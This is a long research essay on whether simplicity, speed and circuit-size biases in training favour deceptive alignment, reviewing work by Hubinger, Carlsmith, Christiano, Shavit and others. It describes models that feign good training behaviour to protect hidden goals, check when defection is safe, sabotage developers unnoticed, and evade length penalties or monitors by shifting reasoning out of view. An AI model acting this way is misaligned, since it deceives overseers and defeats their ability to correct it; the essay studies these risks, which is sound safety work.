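Cohen and Hutter divide a deceptive imitation learner differently, into one part that computes what a human would do and a scheming "subagent" that decides whether to pass that answer on. During training the subagent always passes it on, so a constant function could do its job just as well. They argue that any common inductive bias would replace the subagent with the constant, and that even without such a bias, gradient updates would put the subagent's parameters to better use. In Hubinger's picture, however, the planner itself produces the good behaviour in order to achieve the deceptive goal, so removing the goal would remove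 the behaviour too. The rebuttal therefore works best if a model's skill and its motive are in separate parts of the model. Cohen and Hutter say that it is not a knockdown argument, because it depends on the network's architecture.

They also argue that the subagent would need beliefs that imitation gives it no reason to form. It must believe that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs in training change its weights, and that its later outputs will affect the world. An imitation learner never observes its outputs affecting anything outside the computation. The subagent would do equally well in training with the simpler belief that its world ends when the computation does.

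Hubinger's talk suggests a reply. Text about machine learning is part of the training data, so a good predictor of text has to know how training works. Knowing that it is itself being trained is a further step. Hubinger was unsure when pretraining would make that knowledge useful, but expected it to become useful early in models trained to act in the world. Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitation, and regard artificial agents that plan long-term as a serious danger. Their rebuttal is therefore more convincing for pretraining on human text than for later training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

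### How many bits are at stake

Hubinger described alignment as being some number of bits "underwater". If the deceptive model is 10 bits shorter than the aligned one, developers need to change training enough to overcome odds of about a thousand to one, which Hubinger thought might be fairly easy. A gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. Hubinger did not know which figure was closer.

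Carlsmith tries to estimate the gap in parameters rather than lines of code. A network has a limited number of parameters, so an algorithm that needs fewer of them leaves more for other tasks, which is one reason training might favour it. Carlsmith also doubts that every reason for a simplicity bias extends to goals. Simple theories may predict well because patterns in the world tend to be simple, but there is no "true goal" that a simple goal is more likely to match.

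The first estimate is of how many parameters a model needs to store a concept such as honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to store at least 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes at most about a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model's capacity. A deceptive model can't save that capacity by leaving the concept out, because it has to represent what its trainers want, so only the capacity needed to select a concept as a goal matters.

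To estimate that cost, Carlsmith imagines that the world model contains 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, any of which could become a goal. A 50-bit label is enough to identify each one, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter and the aligned goal's code is about average length, the deceptive model saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the total. The saving is smaller in another of Carlsmith's illustrations, where the training objective is concept number 12,634 in a list and some suitable long-term goal is among the first 100. Writing the first number takes 14 bits and the second takes at most 7, so the gap is around 7 bits.

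Carlsmith concludes that the differences may be very small. That follows if simplicity matters only because it frees parameters that can improve performance, since 50 more parameters would hardly change the loss of a trillion-parameter model. Under a literal 2^−L prior, however, a 50-bit gap means odds of about a quadrillion to one. The advantage could therefore be negligible or decisive, depending on how strongly training favours shorter descriptions, and Carlsmith doesn't assume that SGD follows the 2^−L rule. Fifty bits is also only about six bytes of code, so a little extra code for deception or a different choice of programming language could cancel the advantage.

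If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a strong simplicity bias should also lead training to produce models with that goal, even if the training was all about gold coins and hydrogen never mattered. Carlsmith is sceptical of this. One could avoid this conclusion by supposing that concepts which matter in training become easier to select as goals. But the training objective would then become easier to select too, because it matters more in training than almost anything else.

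A bias towards simplicity could also weaken a model's motive to deceive. A deceptive model performs well partly to protect its goal from change, but if training keeps simplifying goals even when performance is perfect, a goal that isn't already the simplest won't survive. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's response that the model could reason that it should be the kind of model that performs well anyway, since it might turn out to be the one that the inductive bias favours. Carlsmith questions why a model would believe this if it could tell that its goal was not the simplest.

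### The premises each conclusion needs

Christiano's conclusion requires a predictor that weights hypotheses by length and has enough compute either to run whole universes or to reason about their inhabitants. Those inhabitants must want to influence other worlds and be able to reach a likely output channel. The program that contains them must also be shorter than both the honest program and any program that samples the same worlds directly.

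Hubinger's conclusion, that a simplicity bias makes training favour deceptive models, requires all of the following:

- Training selects among finished models largely by their description length, whatever path it takes, and a difference of a few dozen bits has a large effect on the odds.
- The deceptive and the aligned model perform equally well in training.
- Given everything the model already represents, some long-term goal takes fewer bits to select than the training objective does.
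- That saving exceeds the cost of any extra stored machinery for long-term planning and deception, and the result holds in a language that matches the bias of the training process.
- The model can work out the training objective afresh on each input without a penalty for the extra computation.

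## Running time: speed priors and the cost of deceptive reasoning

In Hubinger's simplicity argument, a deceptive model can work out the training objective afresh on every input without losing prior probability, because the Solomonoff prior doesn't penalise computation. A speed prior does penalise it, but whether the penalty is large enough to favour an aligned model depends mostly on how steeply it rises with running time. In the best-known speed priors, it rises very slowly.

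### Levin's Kt and two speed priors

The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined length and time in one measure. If t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x, then

Kt(x) = min over p of [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x)].

A 100-bit program that runs for a million steps has a score of about 120, because log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20. A 110-bit program that runs for a thousand steps has about the same score. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because a program whose score is at most k runs for at most 2^k steps, so an exhaustive search eventually ends.

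Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this idea into a prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). The prior is based on FAST, an algorithm that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program p of at most i bits gets 2^(i−ℓ(p)) steps, so p prints x in that phase exactly when ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x) ≤ i. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, and Schmidhuber gives it half as much probability. The aim is for the strings that no program can print within time t to have a total probability inversely proportional to t.

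Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^−2ℓ(p) / t(p, x),

and propose a variant that follows Kt more directly:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p) / t(p, x).

Doubling a program's running time halves its weight in both S_Kt and S_Fast. Adding one bit to its length halves its weight in S_Kt but quarters it in S_Fast, because longer programs in S_Fast are less likely to come up and also get fewer steps.

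These priors have guarantees like those of the Solomonoff prior. Suppose p prints the first n symbols of a sequence in at most n^k steps. Its term in S_Kt is then at least 2^−ℓ(p)/n^k, so the total log loss of S_Kt on those symbols is at most

ℓ(p) + k log₂ n.

The matching bound for the Solomonoff prior is ℓ(p) alone. For a million symbols and k = 2, the charge for time adds only about 40 bits. For sequences with some randomness, Filan and colleagues allow any loss between 0 and 1 per prediction. If a predictor that knows the source expects a total loss of L_n, then one that uses S_Kt expects at most

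L_n + 2D_n + 2√(L_n D_n), where D_n grows no faster than log n.

This holds whenever a polynomial-time program can estimate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor. For S_Fast, they prove a logarithmic bound only for sequences that a polynomial-time program fully determines. A program for a random sequence has to contain the random bits, and S_Fast in effect counts each of those bits twice.

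Both priors are computable, but not in polynomial time. If either were, a polynomial-time program could produce a sequence that contradicts its every prediction, as in Putnam's argument, yet the bounds allow only logarithmically many errors on such a sequence. The bounds apply to predicting the next symbol of one continuing sequence and, like the Solomonoff guarantees, provide little information about behaviour off-distribution.

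### The price of a small delay

Abram Demski's *exorcizing the speed prior* (2018) says that thinking twice as long carries the same penalty as being one bit longer. Suppose an aligned model takes T steps on an input and a deceptive model takes e more. Under S_Kt, the extra steps add a penalty of log₂(1 + e/T) bits. For ten extra steps on top of 10,000, the penalty is about 0.0014 bits, which almost any reduction in length would outweigh.

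A prior could instead penalize every step by a fixed c bits, giving a program the weight 2^−(ℓ(p) + ct). Ten extra steps then add 10c bits to the penalty, however long the rest of the task takes. The table applies each penalty to Carlsmith's illustration in which the deceptive model's goal takes 7 fewer bits to select.

| Prior | Weight of a program | How much slower the deceptive model can be before the two tie |
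|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2^−ℓ | Any amount |
| S_Fast | 2^−2ℓ / t | 16,384 times as slow |
| S_Kt | 2^−ℓ / t | 128 times as slow |
| One bit per step | 2^−(ℓ + t) | 7 steps |

A logarithmic speed prior therefore ranks the two models almost exactly as the Solomonoff prior does, unless they are nearly equal in length or deception takes far longer than the task. A speed bias would have to penalize running time more steeply than this to be expected to prevent deception.

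### Why a deceptive model might be slower

Hubinger grants that deceptive models are slower than aligned ones. An aligned model can start on the task at once, or after looking up what its pointer refers to, while a deceptive model must first work out that pursuing the training objective serves its own goal.

Carlsmith adds two more kinds of reasoning. The model has to keep checking whether it is safe to stop behaving well, and if it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith thinks deciding to perform well may be easy but checking could be hard. He compares the model to a would-be thief in a police state where officers constantly stage tempting opportunities.

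To estimate how much extra compute deception uses, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If deciding to perform well takes at least ten steps, the deceptive model uses around 0.1% of its compute before it starts on the task. Carlsmith's upper estimate for storing a concept such as honesty was a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. The percentage of compute lost is a thousand times larger, and Carlsmith's best guess is that it outweighs the saving in parameters.

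However, the two percentages measure different resources, so comparing them requires knowing how much performance a network loses for each serial step or parameter it gives up. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and invites others to improve it. A network might also do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task, which would add almost no time. Both differences could be too small to matter compared with ordinary choices, such as when to stop training.

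*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that inference used on a hidden plan makes a predictor less precise elsewhere. If that imprecision appeared in training, the deceptive model would fit the data less well than the aligned one, and SGD could act on the difference directly. A network with spare capacity might not lose any precision.

### Storing the objective or working it out again

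*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (Yonadav Shavit, 2022) compares three programs by both length and running time. The "fast honest" program stores a goal that agrees with the training objective and pursues it. The "simple deceptive" program stores only a very simple goal and works out the training objective each time. The "fast deceptive" program stores both goals and a test for whether training is over, such as whether somebody has factored a number too large for anyone to factor today. The fast deceptive program is slightly longer and slower than the honest one, so a prior that penalizes length and time favors the honest program however it weights the two.

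The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but slower, so which one a speed prior favors depends on whether it penalizes storing the training objective more than rederiving it. Shavit expects the penalty for storage to be smaller, because rederiving the objective means searching through several wrong candidates before finding the right one. Chess programs offer some support, since a few years of better heuristics improve their play as much as an exponential increase in computing power.

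Demski makes a similar argument for the logarithmic penalty on running time. Finding a k-bit answer by brute force takes up to 2^k steps, which adds a penalty of k bits, the same as storing the answer. A program that searches therefore can't have more weight than one that already contains what the search would find. Demski calls this argument "very fake", because it assumes that a search can beat brute force only by storing a matching amount of knowledge.

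A commenter offers systems of linear equations in n unknown bits as a counterexample. Brute force takes about 2^n steps to solve one, but Gaussian elimination takes about n³ steps and needs only a short program. With 1,000 unknowns, storing the solution adds 1,000 bits to the penalty, while computing it from the equations adds about 30 bits for time plus the length of the program.

A capable model could use its world model to work out what its trainers want. This computation is probably more like Gaussian elimination than brute force. If it takes no longer than the task itself, it at most doubles the running time, which adds at most one bit to the penalty under S_Kt. Shavit's conclusion therefore seems to require a steeper penalty on running time than Levin's.

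Hubinger points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) that if running time were penalised more heavily, a deceptive model could store the training objective after all and look it up. But the model would then lose much of the brevity that was supposed to favour it. Carlsmith adds that once a stored instruction to do well in training produces good behaviour, SGD might keep the instruction and remove the goal that led to it.

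Even if Shavit is right about the exchange rate, the argument applies only where path dependence is low. The honest program's stored goal could also differ from the training objective outside the training distribution, which would be an ordinary failure of generalisation.

### Worst-case and average-case time

A model's running time can mean its longest time on any input or its average time over a distribution of inputs. Suppose hard inputs need 10,000 steps and easy ones need 500. A model that uses 50 extra steps to scheme on the easy inputs has the same worst-case time as one that doesn't, but a longer average time. A penalty on average time therefore applies to deceptive reasoning wherever it occurs, while a penalty on worst-case time applies only to deceptive reasoning on the slowest inputs.

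Hubinger thinks a penalty on average-case running time could help, but expects that whether a model is deceptive would then depend on the input. An easy input has a short, direct solution, so a model would save time by not reasoning about its trainers. On inputs that require a lot of complex reasoning anyway, deception might still be the easiest way to reach a good answer.

Shavit proposes training under a limit on worst-case running time. Developers would at first let the network run only a few times in succession before each answer, then slowly raise the number of runs until it performed well. If an aligned model can do the task within some limit and a deceptive one needs longer, training should reach the aligned model first. Developers already have a reason to keep the limit low, because more runs per answer mean fewer training examples for the same compute budget.

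Such a limit is coarse because, if each run passes through 1,000 layers, one additional run allows far more than ten steps of deceptive reasoning. Developers could penalize average-case running time more finely by attaching outputs to a network's intermediate layers and rewarding it for answering from an early one. A model that was already deceptive might evade this penalty by leaving some essential part of the task to the later layers.

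### Whether fast programs generalise

Hubinger's main objection to a strong speed prior is that it would select models that do badly on new inputs. The fastest way to answer familiar questions is often to look up the answers. *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives the example of balls bouncing in a box, where nearly all collisions in training are between close neighbours. The simplest program checks every pair of balls for collisions. A faster program checks only neighbours, but fails as soon as the balls mix. More varied training data would fix this particular error, as Hubinger concedes.

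A lookup table can be slower than computing the answer. A commenter notes that a circuit needs about log n layers of gates to look up one of n entries, but can tell whether a number is odd by reading only its last bit.

A made-up example shows how large the per-step penalty c can be before it favours memorising the training labels. Suppose there are a million training inputs, each with one of ten labels, and the general rule for labelling them takes 10,000 steps. A table of the labels takes about 3.3 million bits and answers almost at once, so it beats the rule if c is above roughly 330 bits per step. If deception saves 7 bits but takes ten extra steps of reasoning, c must exceed only 0.7 to cancel the saving. Any c between 0.7 and about 330 would therefore favour the aligned model without favouring the full table, though it could still favour smaller shortcuts like the one with the balls.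 If deception saved 10,000 bits, the pessimistic figure Hubinger mentioned, c would have to exceed 1,000, which would also favour the table over the general rule.

Hubinger also argues that real data follow a simplicity prior. The laws of quantum mechanics fit on a page but take enormous computation to simulate, and nature does not appear to approximate them to reduce that computation. *Musings on the Speed Prior* also offers the human brain as a counterexample. The brain has a lot of memory but is slow at serial computation, so it probably favours fast algorithms, yet humans learn well. Evolution selects for saving energy, so a speed prior might suit data about living things better than data about particles.

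### Double descent and what it measures

Hubinger's empirical evidence comes from double descent. As networks get bigger, their error on new data falls, rises to a peak, then falls again. OpenAI's *deep double descent* describes the peak as occurring where a network is only just large enough to fit its training set. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* shows this curve for language models trained to translate. The smallest model that fits the training data has the highest error on new text, so Hubinger concludes that a speed prior would select the worst model on the graph.

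This assumes that the smallest network is also the fastest. Doubling the width of two neighbouring, fully connected layers quadruples the number of weights between them, and so the number of multiplications. But a computer can do these multiplications in parallel, and the signal still passes through the same number of layers. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* makes this point, noting that double-descent experiments vary width and so leave speed largely unchanged.

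The curves are therefore evidence about total computation, while the extra reasoning in Carlsmith's estimate consists of serial steps. Penalizing depth would target serial steps, and Hubinger concedes in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that this need not hurt performance, because networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well.

The experiments also put a hard limit on network size, whereas a prior favours some solutions without ruling out the others. At the peak in error, few solutions fit the data, so SGD has little to choose from. Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) similarly explains the second fall in error by arguing that larger networks generalise better because they let SGD find simpler solutions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that double descent isn't peculiar to neural networks and that soft preferences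 among solutions explain it. The experiments therefore don't test a large network with a mild preference for speed.

Critics have questioned how much double descent matters in practice. One commenter on Hubinger's 2019 post points out that the peak disappears if training stops once performance on held-out data stops improving. Carlsmith reports researcher Rohin Shah's objection that current models do not fit their training data, so Hubinger's argument does not apply to them. Hubinger replies to such points that double descent is only a symptom, and that the real lesson is that favouring speed generalises badly. He predicts that the peak should vanish if experimenters make models available in order of simplicity instead of size.

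### Networks of fixed depth

The depth of an ordinary feedforward network limits the time available for each input, but the network incurs no penalty for using all of it. A deceptive model is at a disadvantage only if the task needs the layers that its extra reasoning would occupy.

The extra reasoning still takes up weights. As a commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* explains, a basic network uses each weight only once per input, so it can't store a loop once and run it many times. Each repetition needs its own weights in its own layer, and training has to produce them separately. Ten serial steps of deceptive planning could therefore require suitable weights in ten places. In such networks, more running time adds some description length, so part of the extra reasoning counts toward m, the extra stored machinery that Hubinger treats as zero. A transformer, the usual architecture for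 language models, applies the same weights to every position in a text, but it does this in parallel, which doesn't give it a serial loop either.

### Models that reason in text

A language model can run a serial loop by writing out its reasoning. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running the whole network again for each token with the earlier ones as input. It can therefore use the same weights for thousands of steps in sequence, and the number of steps can vary with the problem. Hubinger suggested in 2022 that this might create an average-case speed bias if models had an incentive to use the shortest chain of reasoning that solves each problem.

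Developers now create that incentive deliberately to reduce the computation used for reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes several ways to add length pressure to reinforcement learning. One method lowers the reward for long correct answers. Two others set a length budget based on the problem's difficulty, and a fourth compares each answer with the shortest correct one found so far for the same problem. Because these methods apply length pressure to each problem separately, written scheming on an easy problem could lower the reward even if harder problems required much more text.

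But a length penalty applies only to what the model writes. Deceptive reasoning could move into the computation behind each token, or into a more compact style. In a 2025 experiment the paper describes, models under a word-count penalty learned to avoid it by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words.

Shorter reasoning might also be harder for people to oversee, but the evidence is mixed. The word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability (how useful the text is to an outside monitor). In a 2026 experiment, penalizing reasoning above a fixed length reduced monitorability in toy tasks. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* compared three methods on three reasoning models across more varied tasks, and found that neither monitorability nor faithfulness (how well the written reasoning reflects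 what the model actually does) always suffers. None of these experiments tests whether length pressure makes a deceptive goal less likely to arise.

Memory that lasts from one task to the next would weaken any penalty on running time. Shavit warns that a model with such memory can spread its planning time over all its tasks. It could work out once that it should perform well in training, save that conclusion and reread it later. Over a million tasks, 10,000 steps of planning would add an average of only 0.01 steps per task. The saved conclusion takes up space, and Carlsmith suggests that this might count toward the model's complexity, much as it would if the conclusion were stored in the model's parameters.

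## Circuit size: whether the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive

A steep enough penalty on computation should stop a deceptive model from making up for its extra reasoning with a shorter description. A penalty on circuit size is steep because a Boolean circuit, a fixed network of logical operations without loops, needs separate parts for every step of its reasoning. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could still be deceptive, and suspected that it could not. Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues that it could, if the smallest circuit for some tasks does its own learning.

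### Why a loop costs gates at every repetition

A Boolean circuit passes bits through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips a single bit. A gate's output can feed any number of later gates but never loops back. *XOR-SE in PTIME* (Jackman, 2026) defines the size of a circuit as the number of its two-input gates, and CC(f) as the size of the smallest circuit that computes the function f. A circuit prior gives more weight to functions with a smaller CC(f). Christiano asks about the extreme case, in which only the smallest circuit gets any weight.

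A circuit needs a separate copy of its gates for each repetition of a step, while a program can repeat the step with a loop. For example, a circuit can check whether a list of n bits contains an odd number of ones by comparing the first two bits, comparing the result with the third bit, and so on. Each comparison takes three two-input gates, because two bits x and y differ exactly when (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) is 1. The whole circuit therefore uses 3(n − 1) gates, which is 27 for ten bits and 2,997 for a thousand. A program that does this with a loop is hardly longer for a thousand bits than for ten.

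The size of a circuit limits both how long its description is and how much it computes. We can describe a circuit with s gates and n inputs by listing the gates in order. Each entry says whether the gate is AND or OR, which two of at most n + s signals it takes in, and whether to flip either of them. The whole list takes about

s · (3 + 2 log₂(n + s)) bits.

Running the circuit takes s operations, because each gate is computed once. A circuit with a million gates and a thousand inputs therefore has a description of at most about 43 million bits, and each run takes a million operations. A small circuit is always a fairly short program that runs quickly, but there may be no small circuit that does the same task as a short program with a long running time.

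Memorising also takes many gates. There are 2^1,048,576 functions from 20 bits to one bit but, by the formula above, fewer than 2^983,000 circuits with up to 30,000 gates. Nearly all of these functions therefore need more than 30,000 gates.

A circuit also has the same gates for every input, so reasoning that matters on one input in a million adds as much to its size as reasoning that matters on every input. Ten serial steps of deceptive reasoning need at least ten gates, and usually many more, since a step normally handles more than one bit. In Carlsmith's illustration, the deceptive model's goal took 7 fewer bits to select than the aligned model's. By a direct count, the aligned model therefore needs fewer gates, unless a stored bit needs more gates than a step of reasoning does.

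### Christiano's question

Christiano imagined searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and then relying on its predictions. The search might find a deceptive agent, which he called a "daemon". He still thought such agents made the Solomonoff prior malign, but suspected they would not arise if the search selected only for computational efficiency. His test case was the smallest Boolean circuit that solves some problem, such as predicting a person's behaviour to a given accuracy.

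The intuition is that one could always make a deceptive circuit smaller by removing the agent and keeping its answer. If a circuit reasons about whether to predict well and always concludes that it should, a circuit that predicts well without this reasoning would be smaller and would solve the problem equally well. The smaller circuit could also never decide to stop predicting well. Christiano adds a second version of the intuition, that a deceptive agent still has to solve the problem, so it should contain a smaller circuit that does only that.

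Part of the first intuition is easy to prove. If a gate gives the same output on every input in the task, we can delete it and pass that fixed value to the gates it fed without changing any answer on the task. The smallest circuit therefore contains no such gate. In particular, it has no gate that only computes whether performing well is worthwhile, if the output would be "yes" throughout training.

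Christiano did not think the question mattered much for its own sake, because almost all realistic training has a strong simplicity bias as well. He hoped that a clear answer would produce concepts that help with harder cases.

### When there is no separate agent to delete

The proof applies only if the circuit has a separate gate for the decision to perform well. In Hubinger's gold-coin example, the planner produces the good behaviour, so the circuit need not contain a gate that always outputs "yes". Removing the deceptive goal would require giving the planner a different goal, and the new circuit might be smaller or larger.

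Christiano points out that the parts of a computation can also be tangled together. In the extreme case, somebody has obfuscated the circuit, using cryptography to scramble it so that it still works but nobody can make out its parts. No efficient procedure could then turn the circuit into a smaller one without the agent, which rules out most of the obvious ways to prove the conjecture. This is not a counterexample, though. Obfuscation usually adds many gates, so an obfuscated circuit is unlikely to be the smallest one for its task.

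Christiano thought defining a daemon was the most serious difficulty. One reader considered defining it as a circuit that optimises more than its task requires, but found that a harmless smallest circuit could meet this definition. Suppose the task is to predict the actions of a powerful agent that makes some random mistakes, and the predictions only need to be fairly accurate. The smallest circuit won't include extra gates to memorise the mistakes, so its outputs will serve the agent's goals better than the agent's own actions do.

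### A task built out of other tasks

Hubinger's argument uses meta-learning, in which a model learns how to learn. In a problem such as "classify this image according to this training data", the input includes the labelled examples. People solve such problems by training a model on the examples, and Hubinger finds it plausible that the most efficient circuit would likewise search for a good model and then run it. The model that the smallest circuit finds need not itself be as small as possible, because the most efficient search does not generally find the most efficient model. If the search favours simple models, and the simplest models are deceptive, the smallest circuit will sometimes run a deceptive model.

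To make this precise, Hubinger treats each task as a Markov decision process, a standard description of a problem that calls for a series of decisions:

T = (X, A, p, P, r).

X is the set of possible states and A is the set of actions. The task starts in state x with probability p(x), and P gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another state. r gives the reward for each action in each state. A policy π chooses the actions, and V_T(π) is the expected total reward of π on T.

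The predicate C(π, x) is true if policy π behaves deceptively in state x, and false otherwise. A policy counts as deceptive if C(π, x) is true for at least one state. Hubinger uses "deceptive" broadly here, for any model that generalises in a way that produces a malign failure, whether or not it has a strategic reason for performing well in training.

Now take N tasks, T₁ to T_N, and a performance bound B. Let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average performance meets the bound:

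(1/N) · [V_T₁(π) + … + V_T_N(π)] ≥ B.

Hubinger assumes that π_learn works by searching for a policy and then running it, and that on one of the tasks, T_bad, the policy it finds is deceptive. The next step is to combine all N tasks into a single task, T*:

- The states of T* are all the states of the N tasks, kept separate even if two of them look alike.
- Each state keeps the actions and rewards of the task it came from.
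- The probability of starting in a state is its old probability divided by N.
- Actions lead where they led before, and never from one task into another.
- The performance bound is still B.

Playing T* therefore amounts to drawing one of the N tasks at random and playing it to the end. The expected reward is

V_T*(π) = (1/N) · [V_T₁(π) + … + V_T_N(π)],

which is the same average as before. A circuit meets the bound on T* exactly when it meets the bound on the original set, so the smallest circuit for T* is π_learn. (If several circuits tie for smallest, the same ones tie in both cases.) But π_learn is deceptive in some state of T_bad, and that state is also a state of T*. So T* is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

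Hubinger calls the underlying problem "forwarding the guarantee". Selecting for small circuits does not make the search inside the selected circuit favor small circuits too. An objective that did both might rule out the counterexample, but Hubinger leaves open whether one exists.

### What the assumptions contribute

A reader noticed that the proof never uses any property of C. One could replace "behaves deceptively" with "makes an arithmetic mistake", and the argument would then show that if the smallest circuit for a set of school subjects makes an arithmetic mistake in one of them, so does the smallest circuit for an exam that draws questions from all of them. The proof doesn't use the assumption about search either, and requires only a circuit that is the smallest for the whole set and deceptive on one member.

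The same reader pointed out that the converse is trivial, because a single task with a deceptive smallest circuit is already a set with one member. The theorem therefore shows that two open questions are equivalent, but doesn't answer either. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be generalized, but replied that its assumptions would be less credible for other predicates. The account of internal search is meant to make it plausible that π_learn and T_bad exist.

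The case for deception therefore depends on that account, and above all on T_bad. T_bad exists only if a search over models finds a deceptive one on some task. Hubinger argues that real data mostly follow a simplicity prior, so a fast training procedure must favour simple models to some extent, and that simplicity favours deception. This relies on the disputed premises of the simplicity argument, so somebody who doubts that the simplest models are deceptive has little reason to expect that T_bad exists.

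The performance bound also applies only to average reward, so a circuit can meet it while failing a task completely. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks with rewards between 0 and 1, and B is 0.99. A circuit that gets 1 on 999 tasks and 0 on the last averages 0.999, which is above the bound. The proof therefore covers circuits that fail openly in training, whereas the zero-error posterior requires perfect training behavior.

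### Whether the smallest circuit would search

Another reader doubted that an efficient circuit would search at all. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a program that does it directly, but such a program would be faster if somebody could find it. Selecting for efficiency should replace a search with its result, for the same reason that it should replace deceptive reasoning with "yes". A circuit could instead work out which task it faces and then apply a policy stored for that task.

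Hubinger concedes that the smallest circuit would probably be a lookup table if the task included only a few learning problems. As the number of problems grows, the table gets bigger while the learning algorithm stays the same size, so the algorithm must eventually be smaller. For example, Hubinger doubts that anything much better than gradient descent exists for finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function.

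A rough calculation shows when a circuit that runs a learning algorithm might become smaller than a lookup table. Any program that runs for t steps can be turned into a circuit whose number of gates is at most proportional to t². If a learning algorithm takes a million steps per problem, its circuit needs something like a trillion gates at most. A table with about one gate per stored answer would therefore stop being smaller by the time the task included roughly a trillion problems. That is a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are about 10^30 inputs of only 100 bits. However, if the algorithm relies on a search that takes exponentially many steps, the table may be no larger than the circuit for the search.

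The reader who raised the objection accepted that a table would lose when there are infinitely many inputs, but expected the smallest circuit to be a collection of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly, rather than a general search. This seems hard to rule out. We can infer from the size of a table that the smallest circuit must exploit some structure in the task, but not that it compares candidate models.

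*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* extends this doubt to trained networks. It defines search as evaluating several candidates and returning the best, which includes gradient descent but not a thermostat. The post argues that the case for search is much weaker when every program has the same fixed amount of computation and training does not strongly favour short descriptions. Its author described Hubinger's argument as a worst-case analysis of whether an efficiency penalty can rule out deception completely. The smallest circuits for most tasks could therefore still be safe even if that argument is correct.

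### Whether minimisation causes the deception

The discussion of Christiano's question in 2018 produced a different counterexample. Suppose we play a series of games against an opponent and look for the smallest circuit that predicts its moves. The circuit has to contain something like the opponent, and so an adversary. The example also supposes that later games differ from the ones in training and that the opponent knows this. Otherwise, one could object that the circuit is just the model of an adversary we asked for. During training, the opponent imitates a player whose strategy tempts us into a response that has a very strong counter. The smallest circuit that predicts these moves contains the same imitation. We win the training games by relying on the circuit, then lose the later ones.

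In this example, the opponent produces the deception and the circuit only copies it. In Hubinger's example, the deception comes from an internal search that doesn't select for efficiency. A later commenter on Christiano's post accepts Hubinger's argument as a fairly convincing answer to the original question, but asks a narrower one: whether minimising circuit size can ever be responsible for deception, or whether the deception always comes from something else.

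If minimisation is never responsible for deception, a penalty on computation could still be useful. The comment describes a hypothetical model M, which developers have selected using such a penalty. M makes forecasts by training a smaller model X inside itself. Human judges can't check a long-range forecast directly, so they look at how M produced it. Suppose M could instead apply the same penalty to its own search and get an equally capable model X*. Judges who understood the reason for the penalty would trust X* more wherever the two disagreed, so their scores would push M towards the safer search. The penalised search would have to be competitive with the ordinary one, and according to the comment it is totally unclear whether the approach would work.

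### Smallest circuits and fastest circuits

Hubinger's post uses minimal circuits to model the fastest programs, but a circuit can be fast without being small. If enough gates can work at once, a circuit's running time depends on its depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. For example, a circuit that checks whether 1,024 bits contain an odd number of ones makes 1,023 comparisons. It can make them one after another, or it can compare neighbouring bits in pairs, then compare the results in pairs, and so on for ten rounds. Both versions have 3,069 gates, but the second is about a hundred times as fast.

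Carlsmith worried that a network could do its deceptive reasoning in parallel with the task, which would add gates but not depth. A penalty on circuit size would therefore apply to this reasoning, while a penalty on depth would not. Hubinger also distinguished size from depth when readers objected that a lookup table would win, since lookup tables are shallow but very large. One reader replied that we could define running time on a machine that simulates a circuit gate by gate, so that the fastest input would describe the smallest circuit. The reader later withdrew the point because typical speed priors don't use such a machine.

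Hubinger's construction would work equally well for the shallowest circuit. Every step compares the same circuits under the same performance bound, so any measure of the resources a circuit uses could replace size. But the construction assumes that the minimal circuit performs search, which is harder to defend for depth because most learning algorithms need far more layers than a lookup table does.

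### Finding the smallest circuit

Nobody can settle these disagreements by computing the smallest circuit for an interesting task and examining it. The minimum circuit size problem is to decide, given the complete table of a function's outputs and a number s, whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the function. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, but there are far too many circuits to try them all. By the formula above, there could be up to about 2^1,680 circuits with 100 gates and 20 inputs.

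Jackman reports that researchers have spent at least 75 years on whether the minimum circuit size problem is NP-complete, meaning that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Ilango offers evidence that it is in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*. Mazor and Pass (2026) show in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia* that, under plausible cryptographic assumptions, one standard kind of proof cannot establish this for approximate versions. An efficient method is unlikely whether or not the problem is NP-complete. Murray and Williams (2017) note in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity* that it would rule out pseudorandom functions, which small circuits can compute but no efficient test can tell from random ones. The method could tell them apart by circuit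 size, because truly random functions need enormous circuits.

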